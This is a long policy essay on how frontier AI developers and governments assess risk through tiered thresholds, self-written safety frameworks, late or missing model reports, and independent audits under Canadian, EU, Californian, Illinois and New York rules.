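In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. Its policy reserved these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company had not established that the model could do this, but could not rule it out as it had for every earlier model. Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights, added filters aimed at weapons questions, and kept the option of relaxing these measures if later tests were reassuring.

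OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI said it was treating the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT agent System Card*, 2025).

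Anthropic was following a rule it had written beforehand. Its policy at the time required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the party that wants lighter duties.

Developers do not apply the same caution at every level. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took a precautionary approach at its lower biological level but relied on judgement at the higher one.

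Cost may explain this. Anthropic had spent months preparing the next level's safeguards by the time it had doubts about Opus 4, so it could afford to apply them early. If the safeguards for a level do not exist yet, precaution could mean holding the model back. A company has the strongest commercial reason to resolve doubts in its own favour at the levels where a mistake would do the most harm. This is an inference from the pattern of decisions, but Anthropic gives technical reasons for its higher-level verdict.

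Precaution also has drawbacks for users, because filters strict enough to stop someone planning a poisoning sometimes block a vaccine researcher. A company that placed every uncertain model in its top tier would soon be unable to use that tier to identify its riskiest models. Canadian departments would have a similar problem if they had to choose the highest option for every unknown. An unfinished design might need a Deputy Head's approval because nobody had decided where its data would come from.

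A department could instead calculate two totals, one with every unknown answer at its lowest value and one with every unknown at its highest. In the earlier example, with 60 known points and 30 uncertain ones, the range would run from Level II to Level III. The department could then plan for a human to make the final decisions and drop that plan if the missing answers put the system at Level II. Canadian guidance doesn't include this method, but it would let departments finish the form early without assuming that unknown risks are low.

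### Sharp edges

Risk usually changes gradually, but duties change all at once when a system crosses the threshold between levels. In Canada, if the mitigation deduction counts towards the level, one point for an audit trail can determine whether an officer has to make the final decision about someone's benefit.

The compute threshold is just as abrupt. Nobody could tell a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations from one trained with 1.01 × 10^25 by using them. Yet only the second model's developer must notify the Commission and assess its systemic risks, unless the Commission designates the first model as posing systemic risk too.

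An organisation near a threshold has a reason to stay just below it. A Canadian team could revise a few answers to avoid a peer review. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations and spend the rest of its budget on letting the model reason for longer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so a company that planned to use 35% might well settle for 32%.

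The largest developers gain little from keeping training below 10^26 operations, because a model well short of that would probably not compete with their rivals' best. Companies just behind them have a stronger temptation to do so. Revenue is harder to adjust, since few businesses would turn away customers to avoid writing a framework.

A company can stay under a capability threshold without changing the model, either by testing less thoroughly or by deciding after a bad result that the test was flawed. Sometimes the test really was flawed, which makes that decision difficult to object to. When Anthropic discounted its test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, the result had made the model look safe, so the decision did not favour the company. Doubts about tests are more worrying when they arise only after high scores.

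### Who can move the lines

Canadian departments cannot redefine their own levels. The Treasury Board Secretariat sets the questions and points, so a department that dislikes its result can only change its answers. But the Secretariat is part of the same government and can make the whole scheme more or less demanding. In 2024, it mostly proposed making it more demanding.

Frontier companies set their own thresholds and judge themselves against them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the categories of dangerous ability it tracked, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. The revision also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and keep its protections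 stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic changed its policy about a week before it released Opus 4. Under the new version, Level 3 security no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. There was a reasonable argument for this, because stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is far harder than stopping an outsider, but the company narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

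A larger revision followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped, in its third version, the promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The company argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. If so, the earlier promise might have made the world less safe. The change also means that a threshold in a voluntary framework holds only as long as the company thinks its competitors' behaviour allows it.

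A company that learns more about a danger should be able to move a badly placed threshold or add a missing one. Anthropic, for example, added thresholds for weapons and automated research in March 2025. Outsiders need to be able to distinguish such corrections from changes that weaken a framework.

The laws help a little. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the state does not decide whether the new threshold is strict enough. The EU goes further by naming some of the risks that developers must assess. The Code's four specified risks include harmful manipulation, so OpenAI, which signed the Code, must assess a danger closely related to the one it dropped from its own list.

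### Pacing development by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the leading AI companies agree on industry-wide limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

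Their suggested yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely options each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower scores are better, a limit on ability would be a minimum score that companies agreed not to go below without further safeguards.

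Perplexity has some advantages over the existing measures. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in algorithms and data, because a more efficient training run produces a better predictor for the same number of operations. Developers also track prediction continually during the first stage of training, so they would see that a model was nearing a limit well before they could run a full set of capability tests. Since the result is a number, companies would have less room for the kind of judgement that decided Mythos 5.1's biology level.

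Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and third objections are connected. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems and carrying out long tasks. This can greatly increase what a model can do without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the agreed limit could therefore use reinforcement learning to build a more dangerous model without changing its perplexity.

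A company could also easily game the measure by choosing a version of the model that predicted the test passages slightly worse, with little effect on its other abilities. Even honest companies would need to agree on how to calculate perplexity, because it depends on the length of a token. A model that scores 8 on four-character tokens predicts exactly as well as one that scores 64 on eight-character tokens. Measuring log loss per character solves that problem, but the companies would still have to agree on the text, keep it out of the training data and let someone check the results.

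Perplexity is also only loosely related to human ability. Language models already predict text better than people do, so the companies could not set the threshold at human performance. They would need capability tests to show which perplexity levels correspond to which dangers.

Kaplan's objections seem decisive against using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker against using it as an early warning. If a model's perplexity fell much faster than expected, its developer could start the capability tests sooner. A company that shifted its effort to reinforcement learning would still have to pass those tests.

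### The case for tiers

Anyone who drops tiers has to either treat every system alike or judge each one separately. Canada's ministers could not usefully examine all 409 systems in the federal register, and if they were required to, they would probably give the visa model as little attention as the translation tool. If no system needed their approval, the riskiest ones would go ahead with only the approval of the department that wanted them.

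Judging each case separately sounds more accurate and may be feasible for a regulator that supervises only a few companies, but the official then has to justify every demand from scratch to a company with more staff and better information. The official is in a stronger position if the company published a threshold a year earlier. Safety staff inside the company can also point to that threshold when colleagues want to release on schedule. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 is some evidence that this works, since the company already had a policy for what to do when it could not rule out the danger.

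Tiers are most useful when putting a system in the wrong one does little harm. The EU limits the harm by allowing the Commission to move individual models across the compute threshold. Canada requires testing, monitoring and a route for complaints at every level, so a system that scores too low still has these protections. The American state laws offer less protection against such mistakes. They impose no duties for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable it turns out to be.

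## When the assessed organisation supplies the answers

Governments leave most of the assessing to the organisation under review because it has information that outsiders usually lack. A Canadian department knows how its officers handle a claim, and it fills in its own questionnaire. A frontier developer knows how it trained its model, and it writes its own framework, tests the model itself and reports what it found.

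California chose this deliberately. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law lets frontier companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. Other jurisdictions have done the same. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, compared frontier AI rules and found that they commonly have developers write, update and publish a safety protocol, often with parts redacted.

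A reader who has only the assessed organisation's answers cannot tell whether they were prepared carefully or chosen because they were convenient. Brundage and colleagues (2026) write that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

### Why good faith matters

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined what would happen if a law made private companies assess their own algorithms. He left public bodies for a separate discussion.

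According to Selbst, an impact assessment has two goals. The first is to make the people building a system think about possible harm while they can still change the design. The second is to leave a record of what they decided and why, which the public and legislators can use later. Assessments are most useful when a project's effects are hard to predict, when its builders could estimate those effects but have little incentive to, and when nobody else can get the information.

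Those conditions also give the builders considerable power over the result. A regulator that doesn't know enough to do the assessment also doesn't know enough to specify it in detail, so it has to leave the company some discretion. The company can use that discretion to investigate properly or to do the minimum.

Suppose a law requires a company to assess whether its hiring software is fair. Its engineers might test the software on applicants with foreign degrees or long gaps in their work history, find that it marks them down, and rebuild part of it. Or its lawyers might run the software on last year's applicants, report an acceptable average and file the document. In both cases the company would answer every question and file on time, so it would avoid a fine for failing to file. Selbst warns that such fines encourage companies to treat the assessment as just another form.

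He discusses some better incentives, including one from American environmental law. A full Environmental Impact Statement is slow and expensive, but a project can use a much shorter assessment if it follows practices regulators have already accepted. This gives builders a reason to choose a less harmful design at the start. An algorithm law could copy this, although companies would then have a reason to exaggerate how closely their systems resembled approved ones.

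### How routine compliance hollows out a rule

A company's assessments can become a formality even when it acts in good faith. Selbst draws on Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague about what employers had to do. Employers set up human resources offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training courses. The staff who did this work described it in terms managers cared about, such as the risk of lawsuits or the profits that diversity could bring. Some of these offices did little to reduce discrimination, but judges came to treat their existence as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law.

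Selbst expects something similar from algorithmic impact assessments, because a law that relies on companies' expertise has to be somewhat vague. People who carry out social impact assessments already report that companies sometimes tailor these assessments to the minimum a regulator will accept.

He adds in a footnote that public agencies do this too, by recasting outside policies in terms of their own main mission. This may explain why the departments behind the Canadian pay and employment insurance assessments answered questions about harm to people by describing faster casework and a smaller backlog. They could write those answers without concealing anything, because both projects were meant to clear cases and the staff described the effects on other people in the same terms.

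Making assessment routine can also help. Selbst cites research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who argued that companies take privacy more seriously once it is part of their ordinary risk analysis. If a developer's release procedure requires biology tests before every launch, safety staff do not have to argue for them each time. But completing the procedure may become the aim, with nobody asking whether the tests are still hard enough.

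Selbst concludes that self-assessment will improve systems only in organisations that want more than compliance. He is more hopeful about the written record, because legislators can learn something even from incomplete records. He also thinks conscientious companies may gradually raise standards across the industry. He concedes that legislators might do better to skip assessments and directly regulate some uses, such as facial recognition, especially if they will get only one chance to pass a law.

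A misleading record can reassure a regulator who would otherwise have investigated. But it also documents what the organisation said at a particular time, so a journalist, a court or a former employee can later compare it with the facts. This check is much weaker if the organisation made no record or if the wording is too vague for anything to contradict it.

### Three failures in the public sector

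Self-assessment can fail because an organisation does not assess its system, assesses it too favourably, or describes it so narrowly that the rule does not apply. An inventory of systems can reveal a missing assessment, but finding an overly favourable one takes evidence about the system itself. A narrow description is the hardest failure to detect, because the organisation has no assessment to show and can say that it never needed one.

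Selbst cites a case that gives reason to doubt that Canadian departments always complete the assessment when they should. In February 2021, the *Globe and Mail* reported that, according to the privacy commissioner, the Department of National Defence had skirted federal rules in its use of AI. Western University's tracking project found public assessments for only about a dozen Canadian government tools, though it did not show how many of the rest needed one.

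In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and performance, reported that 70 central government organisations were using, developing or testing 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems already in use, and only 5% of the 433 appeared in the public algorithm register. The EU AI Act's duties had not yet begun to apply, so many of these gaps did not break any rule. The figures show what organisations do when assessment is mostly optional. They are based on the organisations' own answers to the auditors, which may omit systems that head office did not know about.

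There is much less evidence of organisations assessing their own systems too favourably, because someone has to redo an assessment to find out. One overly favourable answer could be enough to lower a system's impact level, since a single changed answer lowered the employment insurance model's. That new answer may have been correct, but readers cannot check it from the form.

**An organisation can describe its system so that a rule does not apply.** New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers private employers as well as public ones. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose among job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, to cover only employers that rely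 on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. In *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no report might not use such software, might use it and ignore the law, or might have decided that its tool doesn't meet the test because recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the interview.

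The city did little to check whether companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Canada's scope rule is harder to avoid in this way because it covers systems that merely contribute to a decision, but a department still has to apply it. The immigration department has said that Chinook, the tool its officers use to process applications in bulk, contains no AI and makes no decisions. Even if that is true, Chinook could still affect how officers decide, because it determines what they see on the screen. The Directive covers simple tools as well as AI, so the absence of AI does not settle whether Chinook needs an assessment.

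### What company frameworks promise

Frontier developers publish more about their methods than most government departments do, but much of what they publish is hard to hold them to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria came from an earlier proposal based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

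Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% for partial coverage with little detail, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others then reviewed all 780 scores and the reasons for them.

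The criteria have different weights, but the four groups they fall into count equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four groups, for an average of 34%, the highest of the 12. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%.

| Part of the framework | What the scorers looked for | Median score | Best company | Best of every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
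| Risk identification | Known risks, unknown risks, scenarios | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Acceptable risk, measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, what the company discloses | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

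The last column uses the highest score any company got on each criterion. A company that copied the strongest passage on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is the most useful number in the study because it is based on promises that at least one company has already made, rather than on a comparison between a young industry and nuclear power.

The low totals need more caution, because Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark", not a description of what companies do now or could easily achieve. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company manages 18% of its risks. The researchers scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company could score badly despite strong private practices if its document was short, or score well with an excellent document it ignored. They also checked whether a company had set a threshold, but not whether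 the threshold was in the right place.

Other choices affected the ranking. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a site that considers a wider range of company behaviour, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the major revision of February 2026.

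No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Companies often wrote that they would act "as appropriate", or promised to develop a safeguard later without saying what it would be. Several judged risk partly by comparison with their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

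These rules are vague in the way Edelman found employment law to be, but here the companies wrote them themselves. A Canadian department that disregards the questionnaire is disregarding questions set by someone else, whereas a developer writes its own framework. If that framework sets no measurable limit on risk, the developer can assess its model conscientiously and never be forced to conclude that the risk is too high.

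### Late and missing reports

Some frontier developers have also failed to produce documents they promised. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that pledged, at Seoul in 2024 or afterwards, to publish safety frameworks but had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published one either, but they had never promised to.

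Companies with frameworks sometimes released a model without the report that should have come with it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and tests. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* cites the release as a breach of Google's pledge to report such information publicly, and argues that without compulsory reporting the public could not be sure that anyone had tested the model. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model, but considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

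OpenAI released its deep research agent at the start of February 2025 and published the agent's system card more than three weeks later. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had committed in its draft framework to sharing test results. It published the card in August.

A delay of a few weeks is a less serious failure than having no assessment, and Google may well have done all its tests on time. But most of the people who might have objected to the release learned the results too late to influence it, and a new model is used heavily in its first month. The same problem arises in Canada when a department completes the questionnaire before production but publishes it late, although an ordinary benefits system gains users much more slowly.

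Under California law, developers can no longer decide when a report on a new frontier model is due, because publishing it late is now a breach. However, the law does not prevent them from publishing a thin report on time.

### Favourable readings and disputed ones

Outsiders have trouble showing that a developer judged its own model too favourably, as they do with a government department's self-assessment, because the best evidence usually comes from the organisation itself. Anthropic downgraded a February 2026 verdict after learning that filters for biological weapons had been off for millions of exchanges with contractors. The original assessment was too favourable, but the company seems to have been mistaken about its safeguards rather than deliberately skewing the answer. Readers could not find the error until Anthropic reported it.

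The framework itself can sometimes supply the evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's law. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for a model at that level, and said OpenAI had released this one without them.

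OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act independently over long periods, and that it had no evidence this model had that ability. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and planned to clarify it.

Both readings are possible, and OpenAI's is defensible, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to pursue its own aims. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, interpreted it and tested whether the model met the condition. A department with a similar doubt about Canada's Directive could ask the Treasury Board Secretariat, which did not build the system. A developer's framework has no comparable outside interpreter until the state attorney general sues the company.

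The dispute also supports Selbst's view of records. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and an account of the model, which let outsiders compare the two.

Employees can more easily notice an overly favourable assessment because they see the drafts and results that a company leaves out. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, give monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. California also protects whistleblowers. New York's law has no such provisions, so its regulators may have to rely more on what companies choose to tell them.

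### Deciding which models count

A developer can also avoid publishing a report through how it classifies a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This was defensible because OpenAI had more powerful models, but the company had chosen the classification itself, and programmers could build GPT-4.1 into their products regardless of its category. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar effect, but only for a few weeks.

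The California statute uses a compute threshold instead of a judgement like OpenAI's, and the threshold applies whether or not the company has a stronger model. This is an improvement on New York City's hiring law, where the answer depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score. But the developer still does the calculation, and few outsiders have the records to repeat it.

Other parts of the statute leave developers more room. A substantially modified version of an old model needs a new report, but the developer first judges which modifications are substantial. Giving a model to others mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. This exception is sensible because outside testers need access before release. A company would have difficulty relying on it to offer an "experimental" model to the whole public, but would have a better argument if it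 offered the model to 10,000 selected customers as a research preview.

A developer can also rewrite the standard, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have retreated from or sidestepped past safety promises, and no outside standard prevented this. The group campaigns for stricter federal rules, and some of the changes had sensible reasons. But xAI's case is difficult to dismiss. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4's results on cyber tests, released in July 2025, exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

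All three public-sector failures therefore have counterparts among frontier developers, though the evidence is uneven. Missing and late reports are easy to document because the companies had publicly promised them. Proof of favourable self-assessment is rare in both government and industry. Narrow descriptions have mostly led to reports that were a few weeks late or covered a weaker model, but they could matter more now that a developer can avoid a legal duty through its choice of description.

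### The case for self-assessment

Defenders of this arrangement point out that governments could not easily take over. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If a legislature had specified biology tests in 2024, companies would have had to run tests that their models have since outgrown. Anthropic can retire a saturated test in a few weeks, but a state might need a year to amend a statute.

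The companies also have the expertise. In July, Bailey (2026) complained in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the American government had no reliable way to assess the danger from frontier models, no settled procedure for responding to it, and no institution to do either job. He was criticising the government's improvised decisions after the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An official assessing such a model without the developer's help would probably do it worse than the developer, and certainly more slowly.

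This argument is stronger for letting developers test their models than for letting them decide whether the risks are acceptable. A company may be the only body able to find out what its model can do, but it has no special expertise in how much danger the public should accept. The laws mostly leave both tasks to the developer. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, describes this as developers "grading their own homework" and proposes that a federal body decide what risk is acceptable.

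The best argument for self-assessment may be that a published promise can have legal consequences. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's note on the pledges that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, points out that the Federal Trade Commission can act on promises to consumers, even those made in a blog post. California goes further by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks and prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance. California's rules partly address Selbst's worry that an assessment would depend on good faith that nobody could compel, because they make some kinds of bad faith unlawful.

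It also does not treat a false statement as a breach if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Without that exception, a company might publish as little as possible about uncertain risks. But the exception means the state has to show more than that a verdict turned out to be wrong, and the company will hold much of the evidence about what it believed.

The penalties are modest. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Such a company has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and far less for the biggest developers. The EU can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Damage to its reputation may matter more to a company than either fine, particularly if it sells to banks and governments.

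Enforcing promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. The attorney general can check whether a developer kept a commitment to stop a release if a model scores above 0.80 on a named test, but can check almost nothing if the developer only promised to "consider appropriate measures". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can increase a company's legal exposure and regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide, though a company's lawyers may disagree.

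Legislators can limit this by setting a minimum for what the promise must contain. California lists the topics a framework must address, and New York will require developers to describe their approach to each one "in detail". If New York officials enforce that requirement, developers will find it harder to protect themselves by being vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation would still object that no existing law requires the practices in a framework to be adequate. A company could describe weak safeguards in detail, follow them exactly and comply with the law.

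## Independent checks on the assessment

Canadian departments assess their own systems, but they must publish the final questionnaire. If a system reaches Level II or higher, at least one expert must also review it before it goes into use.

Publishing an assessment takes little effort and lets anyone spot contradictions in the department's answers, such as those in PSPC's pay assessment. A peer reviewer can also compare the answers with the department's other records.

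### How Canadian peer review works

Under the Government of Canada's guide to peer review, the reviewer first checks the impact level by comparing the questionnaire with the department's other documents. If the two disagree, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The reviewer then examines the data, fairness, privacy and security, whether the model suits its purpose, and whether the department is ready to comply with the Directive.

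Reviewers can come from other government bodies, universities, unions, advocacy groups or consultancies, and normally need five years' relevant experience. The department gives them material such as source code, data records and bias test results, and access to the model where possible. If the department bought the system, it has to get much of this material from the supplier. Reviewers do not have to rerun the system to check the department's reported results.

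The department finds and chooses the reviewers, signs the agreement with them and may pay them. The guide lists payment, personal ties and institutional ties as possible conflicts of interest. Under the guide, the department should resolve any conflict before signing. The guide also recommends reviewers from outside the department and advises against two departments reviewing each other's work, but the department under review still decides who is impartial enough.

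The Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the program receives the findings and the department's response before launch. The department must publish the review before launch, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full publication. The department can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The guide encourages publishing that explanation but does not require it.

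The peer reviewer has influence but no veto, and the department's own score determines whether a system gets a reviewer at all. Level I systems don't, so the scheme provides no peer reviewer to notice when a department wrongly places a system at that level. The changed answer that kept the employment insurance model at Level I is one a reviewer would have had to check if the system had scored higher. The government could close much of this gap by sending a random sample of Level I systems for review.

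### What different checks can find

An outsider can check whether a developer did what it promised, whether the promise was a good one, and whether the model is safe. A developer can do what it promised even if the promise was a poor one and the model is unsafe.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to give each new model 100 virology questions and to add filters if it answers more than 80 correctly. The model answers 85, and the developer adds filters. An auditor can confirm all this from the company's records, so the developer could pass a compliance audit even if its filters were useless. The auditor would need to know a good deal of biology to judge whether 80 is a sensible threshold, and someone would have to try to get past the filters to learn whether they work.

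Testing the model can also miss problems. When Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for its contractors, an evaluator who tested the public version would have found nothing wrong. An auditor who compared the company's promises with its records of which filters were running might have found the problem much sooner.

Neither kind of check helps much if the developer drops the commitment being checked. xAI's draft framework included capability thresholds, but the company left them out of the final version. An auditor working from that version would have had nothing to check Grok 4's test results against, and could have reported full compliance.

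### Outside evaluators and the AI Office

Under the EU Code of Practice, a company should have its model tested by independent evaluators as well as by its own staff. It can skip the outside testing only if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

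These evaluators test the model, so they go further than most Canadian reviewers. Some are contractors, such as Trajectory Labs, and others are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The company appoints the evaluators and describes their work in its Model Report to the AI Office. The Code calls for a public summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

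The AI Act also lets the AI Office investigate for itself. The office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents do not show whether the developer has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses access.

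No Canadian peer reviewer has powers like the AI Office's. The office also avoids the problem of who pays, because it does not depend on the developer for its next contract. But testing a frontier model takes scarce staff and a lot of computing, and the power to test any model is worth less if the office has the resources to test only one or two a year.

### Illinois's annual audit

From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explains any significant failures and recommends improvements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, adds that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance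 have real authority.

The Act requires the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare what the company did with what it promised. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds are set at the right level.

The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company published with redactions. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and can forbid notes and copies. In the Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill before final passage, the access clause covers "materials" and does not mention running tests on the model. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about filters requires such tests, but the company could object that a compliance audit doesn't need them.

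Developers choose and pay their auditors, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins note that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. If the developer redacts details of a failure as a trade secret, officials may have to decide without seeing them whether to investigate.

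The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A bad report gives the attorney general a much better starting point than the developer's own account would, but it does not by itself stop the developer from releasing a model.

The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but it is not clear what those are for frontier AI. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on the new laws, so it has no obvious reason to understate how much guidance exists. The first auditors in Illinois may have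 to write much of their standard as they work.

### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risk. Applicants must describe their staff's qualifications and the tests they plan to use, and the agency must have a procedure for removing any organisation that misleads it or has a serious conflict of interest.

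A developer has a modest reason to hire one of these organisations voluntarily, because an audit could help it in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This incentive is probably stronger for developers that expect to pass.

An earlier version of SB 813 went further. According to a July 2026 California Assembly committee analysis, it would have created a state commission to write a minimum standard for compliance with the law and an "advanced" standard for systems that substantially exceed that minimum. The advanced standard would have come closest to testing whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, rather than merely lawful. The final law includes working groups to help identify standards, but not the commission or the advanced standard.

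The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies use to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who was materially involved in the subject of the audit as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry. Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their profession's rules.

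Legislators weakened one of the rules on independence before the law passed. According to a California Senate analysis, the 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply to the client as soon as their work on it ends.

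The auditor must list in its report anything it could not assess and any important gaps in its access. Outsiders would want to know this, but the law requires the auditor to give the report to the client and does not require either of them to publish it.

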